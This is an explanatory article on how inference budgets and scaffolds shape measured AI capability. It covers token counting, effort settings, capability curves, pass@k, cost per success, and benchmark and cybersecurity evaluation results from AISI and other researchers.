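# How inference budget splits experts and the public on what AI systems can do

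## What an inference budget is

An inference budget is the most tokens, money or time that an AI model may use on one task. The same model can fail a task on a small budget and solve it on a large one, so what people believe AI can do depends partly on how much computing they have watched it use. Suppose someone's program keeps crashing. They paste the error message into a free chatbot, get a fluent reply within seconds and try the suggested fix, but the program still crashes. An engineer with the same kind of problem gives an AI agent the whole code base and leaves it running for hours. The agent reads files, runs the program, tries a fix that fails, tries another, and stops when the tests pass. If asked whether AI can fix broken software, the two will truthfully give opposite answers.

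Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in April 2026 that the gap in how people understand AI's abilities was growing, and that many people base their view on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that Karpathy himself spends 16 hours a day giving commands to swarms of agents and hurries to use up his token allowance every month.

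### Tokens and the two kinds of computing

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. For English text, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. The count varies with the model and the language.

Input tokens are everything the model receives, including the question, any attached documents, and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything it generates, including some the user never sees. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI leaves these "reasoning tokens" out of the visible reply but bills them as output. OpenAI tells developers that a single response can involve anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A one-line answer may therefore take a lot of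 computation or very little, and the reader usually can't tell which.

Training compute is the total computing a developer uses to create a model, before anyone puts it to use. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the running of the finished model, and the computing it takes is inference compute, which many researchers call test-time compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by the tokens a model generates or by the number of lines of reasoning it explores.

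Everyone who uses a given model benefits from the same training compute, but inference compute varies from one request to the next. The user, the company running the product or the evaluator running a test chooses how much to allow. The two kinds of compute are partly linked, because developers also use extra training compute to make models better at using long reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the benefit of extra inference compute with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning steps answers "sugar cube" and forces each clue to fit. A reasoning system writes out several candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), finds that two fit the clues badly, and settles on the coffee bean. The written steps are its chain of thought, and every word of them uses tokens.

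### Effort settings

Companies let developers set how much of this work a model does. OpenAI's reasoning effort settings are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", although each model supports only some of them. Anthropic's current Claude models have five levels, from "low" to "max". Such scales are common enough that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a single option for OpenAI, Claude and Gemini models in its evaluation software, as AISI's *Reasoning* explains.

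In a coding agent, effort affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks its own work, and how far it gets in a task before it comes back to the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At a low setting, the agent is more likely to ask for missing information than to spend tokens looking for it.

Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort level as a signal that shapes a model's behaviour, not a strict token budget. At low effort, a model still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Two people comparing results at "the same setting" may also be comparing different amounts of work, because levels and defaults vary between models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "high" does not produce the same amount of thinking there as it does on Claude Sonnet 5. It also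 lowered the default from "high" on Claude Opus 5 to "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer who switches between them without ever changing the setting now gets one level less.

Anthropic recommends the "xhigh" setting for tasks that run for more than 30 minutes on budgets of millions of tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can generate at most 128,000 tokens in a single reply, so runs reach the millions because software calls the model repeatedly.

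### Agents, scaffolds and trajectories

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal. In each turn, the model generates an instruction, such as a command to run or a file to open. Software around the model carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to generate its next instruction. The loop ends when the model produces a reply that calls no tool. According to Anthropic, answering a question about which files are in a folder takes one or two turns, while reorganising part of a program and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

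The software around the model is the scaffold (some developers say "harness"). A plain scaffold might offer only a command line and a way to submit an answer. Others add web browsing, a memory that outlasts one conversation, repeated attempts, or further copies of the model that divide up the work. One Anthropic engineer has described designing a multi-agent scaffold so that Claude would build complete applications without human intervention. Everyday chatbots also surround the model with software. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A test of an agent therefore always measures the model and the scaffold together, and its result should not be attributed to the model alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes Anthropic's own evaluations in the same way.

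A trajectory is one continuous attempt at a task. An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can put them all into one long trajectory, which leaves room to notice and repair mistakes, or spread them over several shorter ones in the hope that one succeeds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats these as serial and parallel uses of the same budget. Long trajectories are also limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can work with in one request. A scaffold can get past this limit by replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a summary that the model writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, which let a trajectory continue to many times that length.

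The number of tokens a trajectory has used depends on the counting rule, and different rules give surprisingly different totals. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature that shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, and it includes a worked example of a small, three-turn security audit.

| Turn | New text from tools | Text the model generates | Conversation sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
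| 1 | none | 5,000 tokens | about 20 tokens |
| 2 | 2,800 tokens | 4,000 tokens | about 7,800 tokens |
| 3 | 1,200 tokens | 6,000 tokens | about 13,000 tokens |

Anthropic's countdown includes each piece of tool output and generated text once, for a total of 19,000 tokens. Counting only what the model generated gives 15,000. But the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every turn, so adding up all the input and output gives nearly 36,000. McFadyen and colleagues set their budgets on input, output and reasoning tokens together. Since the conversation grows with each turn, the gap between these counts widens as a run gets longer, and "a million tokens" is vague unless the evaluator explains which tokens were counted.

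### Benchmarks, and what happens when the budget runs out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, which lets evaluators compare models on the same work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that worked before. Terminal-Bench sets technical jobs such as building the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, from its source code. For tasks like these, the grader checks the final state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent succeeds if the reservation is in the database, regardless of what the agent reports in its last message.

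Evaluators usually limit how long a run can go on, because an agent can get stuck or start a command that never returns, and every further turn costs money. AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, lists the usual ways to cap a run: clock time, the number of messages or turns, tokens, or dollars. At AISI's example prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the three-turn audit above would cost about 19 cents. A run of ten million tokens would cost between $20 and $100, or less with the discount for text the model has already processed.

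When a run reaches its cap, the software stops the agent and grades whatever it has produced so far, without reporting an error. AISI notes that such runs are nearly always scored "incorrect". The final tally therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that was far off track from one that was two steps from the answer. McFadyen and colleagues liken testing at one modest budget to evaluating a human expert under severe time pressure. The comparison is only partly fair, because a person taking an exam usually knows how long it lasts, whereas a model may have no information about its limit unless the evaluator or the scaffold supplies it.

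Telling a model its budget can have side effects. Anthropic warns that a model shown a clearly insufficient budget, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours, may decline the task, cut it down drastically or stop early with a partial result. This can look like a refusal or a lack of ability, but raising the budget in a settings file fixes it. A similar problem can occur within a single reply. If an OpenAI model reaches its output limit while it is still reasoning, the response can end before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays for it.

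Evaluators choose very different caps. McFadyen and colleagues found publicly reported limits of 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and one million for FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. They set their own cap at ten million tokens for each benchmark.

### From o1 to long agent runs

For most of the past decade, developers improved AI mainly through larger training runs. Most accounts place the turning point at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company had used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs, to train o1 to work through a chain of thought before answering. It reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent thinking during use, and it charted both results on a mathematics exam. OpenAI showed users a summary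 instead of the raw chain of thought, so from the start the public saw only part of what the extra computing produced.

The Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and details of how to train such a model. By 2026, Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases. Its example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, came in three sizes with about five or six effort settings each. Bengio and colleagues find that, across the field, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinements after the main training stage and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Agents then lengthened the time of use from seconds to hours. Tables of recommended settings now commonly include runs of more than half an hour and several million tokens.

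### Where observers differ

The two people with the crashing program had different budgets, as one used a few seconds of computing and the other used hours. They also had different scaffolds, since the chatbot had only the error message, while the agent could open the files and run the tests. Their access may have differed too, because a free account, a paid subscription, a programme for approved users and a job inside an AI laboratory give access to different models and settings. In practice these advantages tend to come together, so it is hard to know how much each one contributed to what the engineer saw.

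Whether such differences explain much of the disagreement between experts and the public about AI's abilities and risks is an empirical question, and the two groups might disagree just as sharply after watching the same runs. Budgets also complicate capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company policy or a law requires extra safeguards. A model may stay below a threshold on one budget and cross it on another, and someone has to decide what should happen then. Evaluators have to decide whether to keep publishing one score per model or to report results at several budgets.

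## Capability as a curve instead of a score

A capability curve is a model's performance plotted against its inference budget. A benchmark table usually gives one number per model, while the curve shows performance at every budget up to the largest one tested. AISI treats the whole curve as the model's capability and a single score as one point on it.

### How evaluators draw the curve

McFadyen and colleagues build the curve one trajectory at a time. Let sᵢ be the final credit for trajectory i, which is 1 if the model submits a correct answer at any point and 0 if it never does. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the trajectory has used when it first earns that credit. At a budget of t tokens, the trajectory's score is

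Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The capability curve is the mean over all N trajectories:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

Each trajectory counts as zero until it first succeeds and as one from then on, and the curve shows the average across trajectories. Suppose a model attempts a task five times with a cap of ten million tokens. It succeeds after 400,000 tokens in one trajectory, after two million in another and after six million in a third, and it fails in the other two. The curve stays at zero until 400,000 tokens, where it rises to 20%, then reaches 40% at two million and 60% at six million. An evaluator with a cap of one million tokens would have reported 20% for the same model on the same task. When the results are averaged over a hundred tasks, the steps become small enough that the curve looks smooth.

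Because the software logs when each success happened, one set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget. This assumes the model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, which may not be true if it can see how many tokens it has left.

The scoring rule is generous. A trajectory keeps credit for a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one, so the curve can never fall. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or last answer, in runs where the model got no feedback on correctness, and they consider this arguably closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The height of the curve therefore shows what a user would get if someone reliably picked out the best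 answer so far.

### Lower bounds and the slope at the cap

When a cap stops an unsuccessful trajectory, the evaluator learns only that success would have taken more tokens, if it was possible at all. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, since they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Statisticians call such data censored. Since the curve can't fall, a score taken while it is still rising is a lower bound on what the model would score with more tokens. The bound depends on sound grading and enough runs, because a checker that passes wrong answers, or a few lucky trajectories, can push the score too high.

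To judge whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

The slope is the number of percentage points gained over the last doubling of the budget, divided by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.30. The division converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in budget. A model that scores 48% at five million tokens and 51% at ten million has a slope of about 10. McFadyen and colleagues call a slope below 1 weak remaining growth and use it as their sign of a plateau.

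They offer this cutoff as a descriptive convention, and it is very sensitive on small benchmarks. Their FrontierMath set has only twelve tasks, with five trajectories per task in each test condition. One extra success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points to the score and about 5.5 to the slope, so a single lucky run can change a curve's classification from plateaued to still rising.

A curve can also flatten before the model reaches its limit, because of turn limits, timeouts or poor handling of long conversations. In these experiments, the software also ended a run when a second model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent, so some runs stopped before using all their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak growth as a property of their test protocol, and say that other scaffolds might get better results from the same models.

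### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

Budgets range from a few thousand tokens to many millions, so evaluators usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that many people misread these charts. His first example was OpenAI's chart for o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics exam climbs in a nearly straight line. Because the axis is logarithmic, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the budget, whereas the same line on an ordinary chart would mean adding a fixed amount each time.

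Take an invented model that gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in spending.

| Budget per task | Score | Extra cost of the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | |
| $10 | 50% | $9 |
| $100 | 60% | $90 |
| $1,000 | 70% | $900 |

Raising the budget from $1 to $1,000 adds 30 points, and the last 10 account for $900 of the $1,000. If the chart had a linear horizontal axis a metre wide, the first 20 points would fit into the leftmost ten centimetres, and a nearly flat line would fill the rest.

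Ord calls an exponential rise in computing the signature of brute force, meaning the same basic approach repeated over and over. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had tested brute force by letting models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer also rose in a fairly straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the shape of the o1 chart was no evidence that o1 used its extra computing more cleverly than brute force would. Ord guessed that it did, but he couldn't tell by how much because the published chart had no numbers on its computing axis.

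Comparing models at different costs can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's o3, which the company had tuned for the ARC-AGI benchmark, scored 88% on its puzzles, which most people find easy, a few months after o1 had reached 32%. Ord pointed out that o3's top score cost about $3,000 per task, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3, and that nobody had published results for the two models at the same cost. Some of the apparent jump between the models therefore came from spending more per task.

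Ord prefers a higher plateau and a steeper slope as signs of progress. If a curve only moves to the left, the same performance costs less by a constant factor, which he considers less impressive when costs grow exponentially. Later evidence on slopes is mixed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, finds that curves have shifted upward over time and that models can use larger budgets, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues found clearly steeper curves for newer models on three of six benchmarks.

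The comparison with brute force also doesn't account for the size of the tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, says bills may be rising because models spend more relative to what a human would charge for the same task, or because they complete bigger tasks that a human would also charge more for. AISI attributes smoothly rising curves partly to the second reason, since each larger budget lets models complete another batch of longer tasks. The $900 in the invented example would be far too much to pay for a three-minute puzzle, but a low price for a month of engineering.

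### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more is to run the model again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 23% in 5 attempts, 64% in 20 and 90% in 45. Researchers call the average of this chance over a set of problems pass@k, or coverage, where k is the number of attempts. To estimate it, they run n attempts on each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k from the n would include at least one correct attempt. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, a random selection of 5 would include a correct one 78% of the time.

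The formula applies to each problem separately, so substituting a benchmark's average score for p can give a badly wrong result. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each task, and another always solves the same 5 tasks in 100 and never solves the rest. Both average 5% on a single attempt. With 20 attempts, the first model reaches 64% and the second stays at 5%. Rankings can also reverse, because a model that always solves 30 of the tasks and never the other 70 scores higher than the first model with one attempt but lower with 20. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting results for several values of k because further training can raise the single-attempt score while lowering coverage at 256 attempts.

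Someone also has to recognise the right answer. A user who receives 20 answers from the 5% model and picks one at random still has only a 5% chance of being right. To get the full 64%, the user needs a way to check the answers. Tests can do this for computer code and a proof checker can do it for a formal proof, but many questions have no comparable check. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model mathematics word problems and raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they chose one final answer, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the candidates, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that further samples make a good answer more likely to appear but no easier to identify.

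Repetition also fails when attempts aren't independent. If a model misreads an ambiguous instruction the same way every time, a majority vote will choose the answer based on that misreading. If the model lacks necessary knowledge, p may be zero or too small to matter. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia family on competitive programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

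Checkers also make mistakes, which accumulate by the same formula. If a checker wrongly passes a bad answer with probability q, then N bad answers produce at least one false pass with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. McFadyen and colleagues estimated q at about 0.05% for the model that graded Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. In the worst case, that would inflate the score by 0.5 points over 10 attempts and by 4.9 points over 100. They also removed the multiple-choice questions, because an agent with many submissions could guess the answer. Ten independent random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

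### Four meanings of "can do"

People who disagree about whether a model can do something are often answering different questions. For the invented model in the cost table, each of those questions has a different answer.

| Meaning | What decides the answer | The invented model |
|---|---|---|
| By default | The settings a user gets without changing anything | 40%, if the product spends $1 per task |
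| At a stated budget | The cap, the scaffold and the scoring rule | 60% at $100 |
| At its plateau | The height at which more spending stops helping | Unknown, but at least 70% |
| At a price worth paying | The cost of a success compared with the alternatives | Depends on the value of the task |

Most people's impressions come from a model's default behaviour, while benchmark tables usually report its performance at a stated inference budget. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs to know the plateau, where a larger budget no longer improves performance. Nobody has yet found that plateau for this model.

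*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge whether a correct answer is worth its price. It divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of a correct answer. At $2 per attempt and a 5% success rate, that is $40, and if the success rate is zero, the cost is infinite. The paper compares this cost with the fee of a qualified human, whom it assumes to be nearly always right. The formula leaves out the cost of checking answers, which can easily exceed the cost of the attempts. If a person needs $3 worth of time to check each attempt, the expected cost of a correct answer rises from $40 to $100.

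The cost per success is usually lowest well before the plateau. Suppose the invented model attempts 100 tasks once each, and each run stops as soon as it succeeds. With a cap of $100 per run, the model leaves 40 tasks unsolved. Raising the cap to $1,000 adds up to $900 for each of those, or up to $36,000 in total, and solves 10 of them, so each extra success costs up to $3,600. In tests on difficult challenges, AISI found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Hardly any runs succeed at very small budgets, and at very large ones the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal error.

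### One success in 1,000 tries

It is far from obvious whether a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries counts as able to solve it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) addresses the general question of what it means to say that a model can do something.

The case that a model has an ability even if it rarely succeeds is easiest to make in cybersecurity. An attacker may need to break in only once, and failed attempts often cost only money. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks, describes a model that solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, the expected cost of a success was $224. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved. By the same reasoning, if a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries at $1 each, a success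 costs about $1,000 on average, and 3,000 tries would give a 95% chance of at least one. A working attack may also work on other systems.

If a model writes a long program that passes all its tests even once in 1,000 tries, it must be drawing on something relevant, because random typing would essentially never produce such a program. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which better prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. A rare but genuine success suggests a latent capability that is hard to bring out.

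In everyday speech, having an ability involves control over the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. In a thin sense they were able to roll it, since they did, but they don't have the ability to roll sixes at will. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to sink it, because one failure doesn't undo a good record. On the philosopher Romy Jaster's account, which the encyclopedia also covers, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to, and one success in 1,000 would rarely be enough.

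Some AI researchers build a similar requirement into their definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success probability to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as unlocked only if a model solves it in at least two independent trajectories, usually out of five. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of success per trajectory would pass a five-trajectory test about once in 100,000 times. Without some such minimum, the idea of ability becomes meaningless because, as Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible sequence of tokens some chance of appearing will eventually solve everything, given unlimited attempts.

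The argument for a floor is right about the ordinary meaning of "can", and nobody should use this model to do the job unsupervised. For judging risk, the argument from cost is stronger wherever results are easy to check and failure is harmless. Irregular limits the claim in this way too. When an attacker targets one well-defended system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close off the route, so the chance of success within the first few tries matters more than the average cost.

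A single success also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. One success in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so at $1 per run the expected cost of a success could be anywhere from about $180 to $40,000. After 1,000 runs with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Irregular therefore asks evaluators who report that a model never solved a task to state how much they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2.

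## What larger budgets change in measured performance

Larger budgets raise scores a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. The broadest evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity, usually with far more tokens than published evaluations allow.

### Twelve models, seven benchmarks

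The core experiment tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same plain scaffold and the same prompts. Each model ran ten trajectories per task, five with feedback from the software on whether its answers were right and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per trajectory.

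The other two benchmarks are cybersecurity tests that AISI had already run under nearly the same rules, always with feedback. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens. Each task is a self-contained exercise in finding a weakness in a system to reach a hidden string. Five models attempted "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a cap of 100 million tokens.

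McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own cap with the score at the usual published budget to see what ordinary evaluations miss. The published limits for the two software benchmarks are in hours or turns, so the researchers counted how many tokens their own runs had used on reaching those limits. The gains below are averages across the six models, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in budget.

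| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the experiment | Increase in budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
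| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly, but the budget grew by only a little over a third, and all six models were still improving at the cap. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is nearly as large as FrontierMath's, although this estimate is rough because it rests on such a short stretch of the curve. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores rose by only a third of a point as the budget grew 625-fold, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

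On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models is almost as large as the average gain, so the average describes few of the models well. On FrontierMath's twelve tasks, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone without the answer key should expect a gain closer to 8.3 points.

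### Why the software results seem to conflict

In July 2026 AISI reported that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Different starting budgets explain why McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points. The usual limits range from 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and from 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI started near the bottom of these ranges, whereas McFadyen and colleagues started at the top. Most of the improvement happens between those starting points, so a published evaluation captures it only if its budget is large enough.

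AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% increase is relative or in percentage points. The six models averaged about 66% on Terminal-Bench at ten million tokens. If the same increase applies to that benchmark, their average at one million tokens would have been about 41% for a percentage-point increase or 53% for a relative one. Either way, two evaluators who both used a normal budget could publish very different scores for the same model.

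### Cybersecurity tests

AISI first found large effects in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran on models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI capped the budget at 50 million tokens and Irregular at 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and newer models gained more than older ones.

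AISI's runs, capped at 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it, the model was still making progress at the 100-million-token cap. A later version of the same model finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and McFadyen and colleagues found that its progress levelled off before the cap, with most steps completed on average. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress also levelled off, apparently because it could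 get no further. A plateau can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to do.

AISI also converts its results on the shorter cyber tasks into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with an 80% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what recent models can do. At that cap, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

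AISI later repeated the calculation for larger budgets. For the best models available, the estimated horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If a horizon doubled every four months, a 60% steeper trend would double it every two and a half months.

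The 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI had timed human experts on few of them. The lower figure is also uncertain. AISI had reported that, with only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of those long tasks on every attempt and GPT-5.5 did so on five, so the suite was nearly too easy to measure these models. The evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is good, but the factor of seven is unreliable.

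### Why caps cut off the longest tasks first

A fixed cap affects long tasks much more than short ones. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons, and recorded the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

T = c × h^b

Here T is the number of tokens, h is the time a skilled human would need, c is a constant, and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7.

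AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. These figures are rough, and they rise faster than the formula does. Even with b at 1, the formula gives a 40-hour week only 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

Suppose a model needs at least a million tokens for each hour a task takes a human. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is then five times the minimum for a half-hour task and slightly above the minimum for a two-hour task, but only half the minimum for a five-hour task. The model would run out of tokens on the five-hour task however well it was doing. It would therefore look good at short tasks and very poor at long ones, partly because of the cap. For each task, AISI used the successful run that took the fewest tokens, so wasteful agents are unlikely to fully explain why longer tasks take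 more tokens.

Still, running out of tokens can't be the only obstacle. If it were, then according to the formula, 20 times the budget would make the horizon at least 20 times longer, but AISI's estimate rose about sevenfold. Long tasks presumably also give a model more chances to make a mistake it can't repair.

On ordinary coding tasks, the time a person would need is a poor guide to how many tokens an AI agent will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared token use on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with experts' estimates of how long each would take a professional developer. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

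The two results are compatible. Only three of the SWE-bench tasks are rated above four hours, and variation between individual tasks can easily hide a trend within such a narrow range. Bai and colleagues also averaged over all runs, including failures, while AISI took only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. How long a task takes a human can help an evaluator decide whether it needs thousands of tokens or millions, but is much less useful for choosing between one million and two.

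*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the longer tasks models solve are not especially expensive relative to what people would charge. It measures the longest task that a model completes more than half the time for a set fraction of what a human would charge, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. The author concludes that progress is just as fast at a fixed cost, but notes a selection effect, since models solve few long tasks and probably succeed on the ones that happen to be cheap.

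### What newer models do with the extra tokens

Larger budgets also tend to widen the gap between old and new models. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three ways a newer model can improve. It can solve tasks that older models couldn't (reach), solve the same tasks in a larger share of its trajectories (reliability), or use fewer tokens per success (efficiency). They measured all three on the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks.

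Reach improved on all six benchmarks, with the largest effects on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four but did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks, reach improved mostly on the harder problems, which usually take the most tokens. A low token cap is therefore likely to hide many of the successes that set a new model apart from its predecessor.

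Newer models also solve harder tasks, which raises their average token use and makes efficiency hard to compare. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern was the same.

Progress is also uneven, and AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A better return on extra spending may also account for less of recent progress than these benchmarks imply. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that most model releases in 2025 probably did not help mainly by improving that return. It lists gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception, because that probably depended on using much more compute relative to the cost of a human.

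### MirrorCode and runs of a billion tokens

The largest budgets so far are in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. An AI model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. The 25 target programs range from small command-line utilities to programming-language interpreters. A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, and Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that the model can't pass by memorising the expected outputs.

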